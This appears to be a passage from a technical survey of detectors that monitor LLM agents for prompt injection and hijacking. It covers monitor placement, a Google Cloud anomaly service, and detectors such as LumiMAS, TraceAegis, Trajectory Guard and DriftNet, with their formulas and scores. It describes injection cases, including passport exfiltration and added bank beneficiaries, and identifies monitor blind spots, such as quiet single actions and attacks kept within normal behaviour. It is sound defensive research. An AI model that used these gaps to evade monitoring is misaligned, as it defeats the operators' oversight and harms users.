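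Controls inside the harness check the calls it dispatches, but they miss background processes that keep running after their call ends. Five of the 15 paths are visible only to a monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Such a monitor could in principle observe every path except tools that work purely in the harness's own memory, though a real product covers only the points where its developers have placed checks. Kernel records also lack message content and mix the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs.

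Toyoda and colleagues ran live tests on only four of the 15 paths, so much of this comparison is based on analysis of the designs. The gaps also matter more for agents that have more ways to bypass a gateway. A coding agent that can run shell commands has many, while a travel planner whose only tools are flight, hotel and email services behind the gateway has few.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *AgentSight* why it is hard to rely on logs from the application or the operating system alone. If a web page tricks a coding agent into planting a backdoor, the application's log may show a successful script, and the system's log may show a process writing to a file. Neither log shows that the page changed the agent's purpose. AgentSight captures the traffic between the agent and the model and matches it to system events. This slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe*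 (2026) attaches a label for the model's prompt to the system events themselves.

Monitoring inside the model requires access to its internal computations, which providers of closed commercial models generally do not offer. Zheng and colleagues add that research on a model's reasoning and internals does not link them to the effects of the model's actions on the computer. A detector that reads the finished log can compare an early web page with a much later email, but the run is already over, so its findings can only help with investigation, repair and the next run.

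Monitoring at several positions would cover more of these gaps but cost more. *AgentSoV* (2026) proposes a method for choosing which stages of a multi-agent application to measure on a limited budget, and states that there is not yet a dedicated benchmark for that choice. Developers therefore have little direct evidence about which combination catches the most attacks on a given budget.

### A commercial service: Agent Anomaly Detection

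Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial service that reads logs and traces (linked records of a run's operations) in OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data. The service analyzes them asynchronously, so it does not slow the agent down, and Google Cloud calls its assessments near real time.

The service has three layers. In the first, fast statistical and machine-learning detectors pick out unusual sessions, so less data needs closer study. The second examines the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in ordinary language. The third looks at individual tool executions and the history of their parameters. The threat categories are tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, cascading failures, rogue agents and resource exhaustion. Google Cloud lists indirect prompt injection under tool misuse, as one possible cause of unsafe tool use.

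To qualify, an agent must run on Google's Agent Runtime and use version 1.2 or later of its Agent Development Kit for Python. The developer must turn on OpenTelemetry logging and tracing and configure them to capture the contents of prompts and responses. The logs and traces must be in storage buckets in the same US multi-region, with analytics enabled and read access for the service's scanners. The agent must already have produced some data, because the service cannot enrol an agent that has none.

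The service automatically recognises agents that meet these conditions, but it analyses only those for which the customer has enabled it. Customers must first request access through a form.

Google's *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . monitoredAgents . analyzedSessions* lists what the service returns for each finding in a session, which is the detector's name, a probability between 0 and 1, a severity, an explanation and recommendations. The same reference also lists a count of sessions scanned by "Stage 2 LLM judges". Findings also go to Security Command Center, Google's dashboard for security alerts, where Google Cloud adds an overall confidence score and references to the OpenTelemetry invocations involved. The overview gives no detection rates or false positive rates.

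Google sells process-level monitoring as a separate service. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a watcher process that collects information about the processes, scripts and libraries in the agent's environment, and looks for threats such as malicious programs or attempts to escape the agent's container. The watcher can take up to a minute to start. It reports incidents in near-real time and keeps the data it collects only if it finds an incident.

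## Detectors that learn normal behaviour and flag departures

An anomaly detector learns what an application's harmless runs look like and flags runs that differ from them. Its developers train it on ordinary logs instead of attacks, so in principle it could catch a new kind of attack. But it can also flag harmless runs and miss attacks. A travel planner may behave oddly because a hotel's website is down or a user asks for something unusual. A careful attacker may also keep the planner's behaviour within the usual range.

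Tests of these detectors often count agents' ordinary mistakes as anomalies, along with attacks, but a good score on mistakes is weak evidence that a detector can catch injection. Solomon and colleagues, for example, tested LumiMAS on direct injection, indirect injection and memory poisoning, and also on bias and hallucination (invented facts).

### How LumiMAS scores a run

LumiMAS's execution detector takes as input the 35 numerical features that the software computes for each agent's turn, in the order the agents ran. Its encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. The encoder compresses the whole run into a short list of numbers, and a decoder then tries to reconstruct the features from that list.

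In LumiMAS's trip planner, three agents that take one turn each produce 105 numbers, which the encoder reduces to 64. Because 64 numbers are too few to copy all 105, a network trained on harmless runs has to rely on regularities in those runs to rebuild the originals. For example, if long turns normally use many tokens, it can rebuild a turn's length and token count one from the other. When a run breaks such a regularity, the rebuilt numbers no longer match the recorded ones.

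The text detector works the same way, but its input is the sequence of 384-number embeddings, one for each model output. In the trip planner, it compresses them into 32 numbers.

The combined detector joins the two summaries into one list of 96 numbers and passes it through another autoencoder, which has no LSTM layers. Its error therefore measures whether the two summaries form a normal pair, not how well the other detectors rebuilt the original features.

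All three detectors use the mean squared error. For k features with recorded values x and rebuilt values x′, it is:

error = (1/k) × [(x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + … + (xₖ − x′ₖ)²]

Suppose the researcher agent in a travel planner gets stuck in a loop of malicious links. The table gives invented values for four features of this run, scaled so that the values for most harmless runs fall between 0 and 1.

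| Feature | Recorded | Rebuilt | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Input tokens | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Reasoning cycles | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Distinct tools | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.62, so the error is 0.62 / 4 = 0.155. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector would flag the run. But if the booking agent emailed a passport number to a stranger in a turn of ordinary length, the recorded values might be 0.40, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the rebuilt values 0.45, 0.48, 0.33 and 0.22. The error would then be about 0.001, and the detector would not flag the theft.

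### Choosing the threshold

Solomon and colleagues trained the autoencoders on harmless runs only, but they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a validation set of 200 runs, half of which contained failures. The method therefore needs some examples of attacks, though far fewer than harmless runs.

*AegisUI* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious user-interface content in agent systems, sets the threshold for a similar autoencoder at the 95th percentile of the errors on harmless training data. An operator with no attack examples could do the same. This keeps the false positive rate near 5% as long as new harmless data resemble the training data, but the detector could still miss most attacks.

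When a detector separates attacks from harmless runs poorly, the threshold with the highest F1 may flag most harmless runs, because flagging everything in an evenly split set already gives an F1 of 0.67. Tuning for F1 may partly explain some of LumiMAS's high false positive rates.

### What LumiMAS caught

For each application, Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs, using GPT-4o mini as the agents' model. They tested direct injection on the trip planner, indirect injection on a five-agent application that writes Instagram posts about products, and memory poisoning on a three-agent application that analyses home inspection reports. Each test set had 100 harmless runs and 100 runs with a failure, and they averaged the results over five repetitions with different random seeds.

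LumiMAS was compared with two kinds of language-model judge, both running on GPT-4o. One read each agent's input and output and labelled the pair as normal or anomalous. The other was an agent that could also search the web before deciding.

The remaining baseline was LogBERT (Guo, Yuan and Wu, 2021), a detector for ordinary computer logs. It first reduces each log message to a template, which discards details such as names and addresses. During training on normal logs, it hides some of the templates and learns to predict them from the rest. In use, it flags a sequence when too many of the real templates are missing from its lists of likely candidates. On three sets of logs from supercomputers and a distributed file system, it achieved F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.97. Because LogBERT uses the order of events and not their wording, it is useful for testing how much of an attack can be detected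 from order alone.

| Detector | Direct: F1 | Direct: false positive rate | Indirect: F1 | Indirect: false positive rate | Memory: F1 | Memory: false positive rate | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS, execution | 0.734 | 0.400 | 0.944 | 0.086 | 0.626 | 0.754 | 0.003–0.010 |
| LumiMAS, text | 0.819 | 0.234 | 0.910 | 0.092 | 0.714 | 0.282 | 0.027–0.079 |
| LumiMAS, combined | 0.803 | 0.238 | 0.941 | 0.060 | 0.536 | 0.654 | 0.032–0.102 |
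| LogBERT | 0.665 | 0.724 | 0.960 | 0.052 | 0.765 | 0.396 | 0.004–0.007 |
| Language-model judge | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.681 | 0.872 | 0.814 | 0.296 | 7.3–18.0 |
| Judge with web tools | 0.760 | 0.427 | 0.698 | 0.662 | 0.749 | 0.266 | 10.5–34.6 |

The combined detector's seemingly excellent result on indirect injection depends heavily on the attack used. The malicious web server trapped agents in a chain of links, which Solomon and colleagues call a form of exhaustion. A looping agent takes more time, uses more tokens and adds events to the log. The execution detector caught 97% of these attacks without using any of the text, and LogBERT had the highest F1 of all six. The result is good evidence that anomaly detectors can catch runaway loops, but it provides little evidence about whether they can catch an injection that makes an agent send one inconspicuous email.

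*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests detection of quieter attacks. The test runs came from the *RAS-Eval* benchmark (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), whose attacks overwrite what the agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, or both. A classifier given only tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of each response had an AUROC of 0.640. With embeddings of the arguments and responses, the AUROC was 0.917, but in one test the classifier still caught only 37% of attacks that changed only a tool's input. The stolen passport number is a similar case, because the call is ordinary except for its recipient and contents. Zavrak's classifier learned from labelled attacks and did not use timing or token counts, so the comparison with LumiMAS is indirect.

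Memory poisoning was the hardest of the three for LumiMAS to detect. The poisoned documents gave the agents false information but no reason to work differently, and the execution detector flagged 80% of attacked runs and 75% of harmless ones. The text detector did better, although it can detect the poison only through what the agents write. The combined detector classified 47.7% of runs correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

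Part of that failure comes from how the combined detector joins its inputs. Solomon and colleagues also tested a version that puts the execution features and embeddings into a single autoencoder from the start, instead of joining two finished summaries. F1 on memory poisoning rose from 0.536 to 0.745, and the false positive rate fell from 0.654 to 0.380. Both also improved for direct injection (0.851 and 0.166) and indirect injection (0.982 and 0.030), but F1 fell for hallucination and bias. A language-model judge still did better on memory poisoning, with an F1 of 0.853 and a false positive rate of 0.108 when the judge was the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

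### Three direct injections, two platforms

The direct injection figures are averages over three attacks that had very different results. The table gives recall for each attack. The false positive rate is the same in each row because all three rows use the same harmless runs.

| LumiMAS detector | Misinformation | Exhaustion | Backdoor | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.578 | 0.400 |
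| Text | 0.964 | 0.946 | 0.684 | 0.234 |
| Combined | 0.884 | 1.000 | 0.642 | 0.238 |

The combined detector caught every exhaustion attack but missed more than a third of the backdoors. The execution detector was only slightly more likely to flag backdoored runs than harmless ones.

Its high recall on misinformation is more surprising, because false statements don't necessarily change how agents work. One possible reason is that the execution features include the length and complexity of the input, and the attack added text to the user's request. If so, the detector may have been responding to the length of the request rather than its effect on the agents, and an attacker could evade detection by adding less text.

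Solomon and colleagues repeated the misinformation attack on a second platform, LangGraph. On an application in which five agents write a short story, the combined detector had an F1 of 0.990 and flagged 1% of harmless runs. On a LangGraph version of the trip planner, its F1 was 0.698 and it flagged 38% of harmless runs. On the same trip planner, the text detector had an F1 of 0.893 and flagged 9% of harmless runs, while a language-model judge had an F1 of 0.952. The best detector depends on the application as well as the attack, and an operator would have to run tests to find it.

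Across all seven scenarios on the main platform, including hallucination and bias, the text detector had the best average F1, 0.772, with an average false positive rate of 0.245. The combined detector came second, with an F1 of 0.754 and a false positive rate of 0.267, and the better of the two judges had an average F1 of 0.718. The combined detector's main advantage over the judges is speed, since the fastest judge took 8.4 seconds on average, 148 times as long.

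### Explaining an alarm

When a LumiMAS detector flags a run, a language-model agent reads the log and assigns it to one of six categories: harmless, bias, hallucination, direct injection, indirect injection or memory poisoning. If it chooses "harmless", the software cancels the alarm. Solomon and colleagues report that this removes about 60% of false positives on average but causes what they call a slight decrease in recall.

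This step can lower recall considerably. In the test of it, the combined detector's false positive rate on the misinformation attack fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but its recall fell from 0.90 to 0.75. On indirect injection, the false positive rate fell only from 0.03 to zero, while missed attacks rose from 3 in 100 to 15 in 100. Checking a run also took more than ten seconds in both cases, so an operator who waits for the verdict loses most of the speed advantage.

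The classifier labelled 95% of harmless runs correctly but was worse at naming attacks. It misclassified most cases of indirect injection and memory poisoning, and often mistook attacks for hallucinations. Solomon and colleagues suggest that this happens because a successful attack, like a hallucination, makes an agent's output stop matching its input. An operator who sees an attack labelled as a hallucination may run the task again and leave the poisoned document in place.

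A second agent, for root-cause analysis, uses the classification and the log to identify which agent introduced the problem and explain how it spread. It identified the responsible agent more accurately than the judges did for attacks, but slightly less accurately for hallucination and bias. Experts who compared a sample of the explanations with the true causes rated them 7.3 out of 10 on average. Explanations of direct injection received the lowest rating, 6.9.

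### When the application changes

A detector trained on normal runs can become useless when the developer changes how the application normally behaves. When Solomon and colleagues gave the trip planner's agents a tool for checking the weather without retraining the detector, the false positive rate rose from 0.25 to 0.89. Recall was perfect, but only because the detector flagged nearly everything. Rewording one agent's description without changing its meaning raised the false positive rate only to 0.27.

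Retraining the combined detector takes about five minutes on a graphics card or a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. Preparing the new data is likely to take more work, because a developer who adds a tool must first collect or simulate enough harmless runs that use it. Somebody must also check that those runs are harmless, or the detector will learn an attack as part of normal behaviour.

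### TraceAegis: rules mined from normal logs

LumiMAS's error score does not show which expectation a run violated. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) try to make normal behaviour explicit by extracting rules from logs of past runs. Their software needs only the order of the tool calls and each tool's input and output, which a gateway can record.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, asks a triage tool for suitable departments and then fetches a checklist from each one. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order. A detector that compared whole runs would treat the two orders as different patterns, although the order doesn't matter.

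TraceAegis avoids this by arranging the tools in levels. It first gives each tool a level based on the tool's earliest position in any run, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the runs. This puts the keyword tool at the top, the triage tool below it, and the departments side by side at the bottom. TraceAegis can then split the patient's run into two short units, keywords–triage–orthopaedics and keywords–triage–psychiatry, and compare each with earlier runs.

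Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit. For example, if knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the model merges these into a general rule that either symptom justifies a visit to orthopaedics.

The detector checks a new run in two steps. The structural check flags the run if it contains a unit that never appeared in the normal logs, such as a call to orthopaedics before the keyword lookup. If the structure is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions of the matching rules hold. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic would pass the structural check but fail the rule check.

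The method relies on clean training logs. Liu and colleagues designed it so that new runs can add relations between tools but never remove old ones. If an attacked run enters the logs, adding more harmless runs will not correct the mistake.

They tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles a company's purchase requests. For each, they collected 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had tool sequences that do not occur in normal use. Some of these came from indirect injection, in which a malicious tool response told the agent to ignore its instructions. Others came from users who asked for things outside the agent's purpose, such as a search for sensitive files. The remaining abnormal runs followed a familiar sequence but contained a wrong match, such as back pain matched with psychiatry. These are closer to ordinary errors or corrupted data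 than to injection. The results do not separate the injections from the improper requests, so there is no recall figure for injection alone.

| Language model used | Clinic: model alone, F1 | Clinic: TraceAegis, F1 | Purchasing: model alone, F1 | Purchasing: TraceAegis, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

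The mined rules improved detection with every model, but accuracy still depended on the model used. The published precision and recall imply that, on the clinic agent, TraceAegis flagged about 3% of harmless runs with DeepSeek-V3 and about 36% with the smaller Gemma model. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences on the purchasing agent and 130 of the 150 wrong matches. With Gemma, it caught only 64 of the wrong matches.

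Most of the benefit came from splitting runs into units. With DeepSeek-V3, F1 on the clinic agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the levels, but only to 0.908 without the rules about conditions. Rules learned from whole runs were tangled, and one merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single pattern.

The best evidence on injection comes from a test inside a technology company. Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities in five stages, from collecting context to writing a report. In a controlled setting, testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. Some attacks made the agent write its report before verifying its findings, and others replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacked runs, or 94.3%. Liu and colleagues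 report no false positive rate for this test. The agent's fixed workflow also suits a detector that checks the order of steps, so TraceAegis would probably do worse on an agent whose harmless runs vary more.

All of these tests involved one agent and its tools. Of the systems here, only LumiMAS has results for injection in multi-agent applications.

### Trajectory Guard: why averaging failed

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a detector for a single agent's plan (the sequence of steps it takes for a given task). The paper is useful partly because it reports two approaches that did not work well enough.

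The simplest approach was to embed each step, average the embeddings and look for unusual averages. Three standard methods for finding outliers had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69 on these averages. In a plan of ten steps, one bad step contributes only a tenth of the average, so the plan still looks much like a good one. An injection that hijacked only part of a plan would be diluted in the same way. Averaging also discards the order of the steps.

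Advani then trained an embedding model to place each task near its own plan. This raised F1 to about 0.82 because the detector could now flag plans that looked normal by themselves but did not fit their tasks. However, the model still did not account for the order of steps, and training on plans in one format transferred poorly to another.

The final version has two parts. One turns the task into a list of 128 numbers. The other is a recurrent network, similar to LumiMAS's LSTM, that reads the steps in order, compresses them into another 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the sequence. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

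loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The reconstruction loss is again a mean squared error, and it grows when the steps do not form a familiar sequence. The contrastive loss compares the task's distance from its own plan with its distance from the plan for some other task:

contrastive loss = max(0, distance to own plan − distance to other plan + 1)

For example, if the distances are 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero only when the other plan is at least 1 further away. The reconstruction loss can miss a sensible plan for the wrong task, which may be easy to rebuild, and the contrastive loss can miss a plan with one misplaced step, which may still lie close to its task. On the validation set, using both losses gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive loss alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction loss alone.

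Advani trained the model on 5,752 normal plans. GPT-5 made anomalies by inserting one to three steps that did not belong. In one case, it inserted a search for new applications to download among a customer's requests to a phone company. As with LumiMAS, Advani used only normal examples for training but used anomalies to choose the threshold. The detector's F1 was 0.88 on one set of altered plans and 0.94 on the other. It took 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics card, while the fastest language-model judge took 557. F1 fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more, because the 128 numbers have to represent the whole sequence.

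These tests use faulty plans, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe Trajectory Guard as a detector of non-adversarial anomalies. An inserted step resembles a partial hijack, but the instructions given to GPT-5 called for steps logically inconsistent with the rest of the plan, whereas an attacker would prefer steps that fit.

Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections. It caught 92% of 184 logs of ordinary failures in multi-agent systems and 86% of the 3,802 attacks from RAS-Eval. The RAS-Eval attacks are closer to injection, but many of them replace a tool's input directly instead of getting the agent to change it. Fu and colleagues also ran them on only one model, GLM4-Flash.

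Neither collection, as Advani used it, contained normal runs, so the test measures recall but not the false positive rate. A detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%. This is a serious gap because the RAS-Eval agents use different tools from those in the training data, and the detector might rate their harmless runs as just as abnormal as the attacked ones. The false positive rate could be measured, since Zavrak obtained 605 harmless runs from the same benchmark.

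## Detectors trained on labelled attacks

A supervised detector learns from runs with labels such as "attacked" and "harmless", so it can learn which unusual events suggest an attack, whereas an anomaly detector can only measure how unusual a run is. For example, an unfamiliar hotel in a travel planner's log is harmless, but an email to a stranger just after the agent has read a suspicious page probably is not. If the labels cover individual steps, the detector can also learn to find the step where the attack began. However, someone has to supply the labels, and the detector may learn an accidental difference between the attacked and harmless examples instead of signs of the attack itself.

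### How much labels help

In two comparisons on multi-agent applications, classifiers trained on labelled runs were slightly more accurate than detectors trained only on normal runs, although both comparisons covered ordinary errors and not injections. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, recorded runs of a stock-market assistant with three agents and a writing assistant with nine. They labelled a run as anomalous if it left the expected path, produced an error or used any agent or tool more than once. A classifier trained on these labels judged 98% of the stock-market runs correctly, compared with 96% for the best detector trained only on normal runs. On the writing assistant, the figures were 95% and 90%. The gap is small, probably because the detectors' inputs included counts of steps and tools, which rise when an agent repeats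 itself.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on a harder problem. Its agents solved escape-room puzzles that required maths, code and planning, and software checked each action against a known answer. The best detector without labels had an AUROC of 0.60, and the best trained on normal actions had 0.70. With labels for 5% of the errors, the best AUROC rose to 0.80, and with all the labels it reached 0.88. A wrong answer to a puzzle can look much like a right one, just as an email call with the wrong recipient can look much like a correct call. Labels may therefore help most against the quiet injections that LumiMAS is poorly suited to catching.

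### The AgentDrift dataset

Pinjari's AgentDrift, with 12,536 synthetic runs, is the largest public source of step labels for prompt injection. A single language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote each run in one go, including the agent's reasoning, the tool results and the labels, so no agent actually carried out the runs. The prompt contained a task, a list of permitted tools, and an invented user with an employer and three or four contacts. The tasks cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records.

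The prompt also fixed the order of the labels, which depends on the type of run.

| Type of run | Runs | Order of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4,000 | Benign throughout |
| Harmless look-alike | 1,500 | Benign throughout |
| Resisted attack | 1,500 | Benign, failed injection, benign |
| Full hijack | 3,136 | Benign, injection point, hijacked to the end |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | Benign, injection point, one or two hijacked, benign |
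| Delayed hijack | 900 | Benign, injection point, benign, one hijacked, benign |

A program then checked every run and rejected 3,364 of 15,900 candidates, mostly because they called a tool that the domain did not have. Banking lost the most candidates because the model repeatedly tried to steal data by forwarding emails, which no banking tool could do. As a result, the dataset has only 256 full hijacks in banking, compared with 720 in each of the other domains. A manual audit of 1,200 accepted runs found that 99.6% were correctly labelled.

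*AgentTracer* (2026) labels logs of attacks that agents actually carried out. It ran cases from two existing benchmarks and marked by hand the line of each log where malicious content first reached the agent. Using real runs avoids invented behaviour, but it produced only 1,292 logs, about a tenth as many as AgentDrift.

### How DriftNet reads a run

Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on AgentDrift. In one of the training runs, a bank customer asks to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The agent looks up the customer's credit score and then the account balance, and both steps are benign. Step 3 is the injection point, where the fee lookup returns a $500 fee along with a made-up policy that requires the agent to send sensitive information to an outside address for approval. Step 4 is hijacked because the agent accepts the policy and registers the outside address as a beneficiary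 of the account.

DriftNet joins the tool name, reasoning, arguments and observation of each step into one text, and a ready-made language encoder turns that text into an embedding of 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe the step's arguments:

- whether they contain an email address;
- whether they contain an address outside the user's known contacts and their organisations;
- a scaled measure of how many such outside addresses there are;
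- whether they contain an outside web link.

At step 3 of the banking run, all four values are zero because the agent has read the outside address but has not used it. At step 4 they are 1, 1, 0.33 and 0. They record whether a recipient is an outsider, but not who the recipient is.

The resulting 772 numbers per step go into a small Transformer, a neural network that represents each step using information from the others. The version that Pinjari and Saint-Germain selected has three layers and about 1.8 million trainable parameters. Because it uses later steps as well as earlier ones, the network can use the odd beneficiary at step 4 to interpret the policy at step 3.

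Call the network's final representation of step t hₜ, in a run of T steps. Two outputs use these representations:

probability that the run is compromised: ŷ = σ(f((h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T))

probabilities of the four labels for step t: qₜ = softmax(g(hₜ))

Here f and g are small neural networks, σ converts a number into a probability, and softmax converts four numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. DriftNet gives each step its most probable label. Like the first version of Trajectory Guard, it averages over steps. But it does so only after the Transformer has combined information from the whole run, so a single bad step can affect every term in the average.

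Training minimises both kinds of error together:

loss = run loss + λ × step loss, with λ = 1

run loss = −[1.27 × y × log ŷ + (1 − y) × log(1 − ŷ)]

step loss = −(α₁ log p₁ + … + α_T log p_T) / (α₁ + … + α_T)

In the run loss, y is 1 for a compromised run and 0 for any other, and training averages this loss over a batch of runs. In the step loss, pₜ is the probability DriftNet assigned to the correct label of step t, and αₜ is a weight that makes rare labels count for more. The weights are 0.08 for benign steps, 0.34 for hijacked steps, 0.76 for injection points and 2.81 for failed injections, which make up 2.1% of all steps.

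As an invented example, suppose that partway through training, DriftNet gives the banking run a 0.9 probability of being compromised and gives the correct labels of its four steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The run loss is 0.134 and the step loss is 0.382, for a total of 0.516. The uncertain injection point accounts for about four-fifths of the step loss, so the next adjustment to the network will mostly target that step.

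### Measuring whether the detector found the right steps

A detector that labels nearly every step correctly could still place each entry point one step too late. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore use two stricter measures on attacked runs. The exact-match score is 1 if the predicted injection point is the true one, with no others marked, and 0 otherwise. For the hijacked steps, they divide the number of steps in both the predicted and true sets by the number in either:

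overlap = |predicted ∩ true| / |predicted ∪ true|

If an attacker hijacks steps 4, 5 and 6 and the detector marks 5, 6 and 7, the two sets share two of four distinct steps, so the overlap is 0.5. An operator who undid only the marked actions would leave the attacker's step 4 in place and reverse the user's step 7.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

AgentDrift has only 250 task templates, and in its standard split nearly all of them appear in both the training and test data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used an alternative split in which the training, validation and test runs share no tasks. They tried 20 configurations, chose the one that did best on the validation runs and evaluated it once on the 1,722 test runs.

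DriftNet's F1 was 0.983. It found the exact entry point in 98.7% of the 775 attacked runs, and the average overlap for hijacked steps was 0.979. The table compares DriftNet with a simple baseline that Pinjari and Saint-Germain retrained on the same split. The baseline is a logistic regression on six features, including the number of steps, the number of outside recipients and matches with a list of 26 suspicious terms.

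| Test runs | Number | Flagged by the baseline | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijack | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Resisted attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless look-alike | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Other harmless runs | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

DriftNet's advantage is largest on partial and delayed hijacks, in which most steps serve the user. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this to reading the steps in order, but the comparison cannot establish that because the baseline also lacks the text embeddings. The paper does not test a version of DriftNet with the embeddings but without the order of the steps, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

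Pinjari and Saint-Germain contrast DriftNet, which uses four labels, with StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter language model that labels each action as safe or unsafe. An operator can use DriftNet's extra labels to decide which source to distrust and which actions to undo.

### Shortcuts in the data

DriftNet could have achieved part of this score without recognising attacks. Pinjari generated the different types of run in parallel, and in four of the five domains most of the invented users ended up in only one type. A lookup table can exploit this by matching a test run's user, company and contacts to the training data and predicting the most common label among the matches. It is right for 86.1% of test runs in the standard split and 86.9% in DriftNet's split, where always answering "not attacked" would be right for 55%. DriftNet's four extra features do not reveal the user's identity, but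 its embeddings include names, companies and addresses.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that this cannot explain the step labels, since a user's identity does not determine where in a run the injection appears. In this dataset, though, it nearly does, because the injection step depends on the type of hijack, and a familiar name often reveals the type. The injection is at step 3 in 2,850 of the 3,136 full hijacks and at step 2 in 2,397 of the 2,400 partial and delayed ones, so knowing the type is enough to identify the step in about 95% of attacked runs.

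The email runs are the best evidence that DriftNet does more than recognise names. All types of email run use the same 47 worlds, and the lookup gets only 48% of them right in the standard split, yet DriftNet has an F1 of 0.990 on email. Pinjari recommends replacing names with placeholders or keeping the test worlds out of training. Pinjari and Saint-Germain leave both tests to future work.

The agents' written reasoning gives DriftNet another shortcut. The prompts required an agent that resisted an injection to explain why, and these explanations average 54 words, while most reasoning in the dataset is a single short sentence. An agent that recovered from a partial hijack had to state what had gone wrong. DriftNet reads this reasoning, and in the runs where the baseline fails, the reasoning often comes close to saying that an attack occurred. A real agent may ignore an injection without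 comment, or return to its task without noticing that it had strayed. On such runs, DriftNet may score lower than the 100% it achieved on resisted attacks and the 98.6% on partial hijacks.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar problem in runs by real models. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard test. When they compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. Adding such matched harmless examples to the training data greatly reduced false alarms from their own detector, which reads a model's internal state. AgentDrift has no matched pairs of this kind.

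### What DriftNet missed

Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 26 of DriftNet's errors. Of the 12 missed attacks, eight were delayed hijacks, three were partial and one was full. In nine of the 12, the observation at the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction, so the generator had apparently failed to write the requested attack. These nine misses may be due to faults in the data, not the detector. But they report this check only for the errors, so it is unclear how many of the 763 attacks that DriftNet caught also lack a readable instruction. If many do, DriftNet must have detected them from something other than a readable instruction.

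In 11 of the 12 misses, the hijacked action, such as freezing a bank card or moving an email to another folder, stayed inside the user's own systems. The four extra features cannot detect such actions. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help much, because DriftNet gave 11 of the missed runs a probability below 0.12. Its false alarms had similarly extreme scores, with 12 of the 14 above 0.99.

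Six of the false alarms were in web browsing, where harmless agents often open outside links. A travel planner would have the same problem, because its booking agent has to contact hotels and airlines outside the traveller's contacts. AgentDrift's look-alikes contain alarming words, and three-quarters mention a sum of $5,000, but only about 10% involve an outside recipient. The 2.9% false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the detector would flag harmless messages to strangers.

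### From one generator to other agents

Each AgentDrift run is a log of a single agent's tool calls, 3 to 11 steps long. Some of the injections tell the agent to copy them into everything it writes, an idea from Lee and Tiwari's self-replicating attack, but no second agent reads the result. DriftNet's scores therefore don't show that it can follow an attack through a conversation among several agents. In the travel planner, the injection point would be in the researcher's steps and the hijacked action in the booking agent's, and DriftNet has not been tested on connecting steps from different agents. It has also been tested only on complete runs, so how early it could raise an alarm is unknown.

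Detectors may also work less well with tools they were not trained on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) finds that only 7 of the 67 tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which real models work in simulated applications, appear in AgentDrift. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's task split does not test how well detectors transfer to other tools, because its training and test runs use the same five sets of tools.

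Detectors trained on labelled text have performed worse on data from sources outside their training set. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that classifiers for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test data came from the same 18 collections as the training data, and 0.912 when the test collection was new. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found a much larger drop for PIGuard, a classifier that screens tool results. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of injections in a benchmark similar to its training data and 2.1% in AgentDojo.

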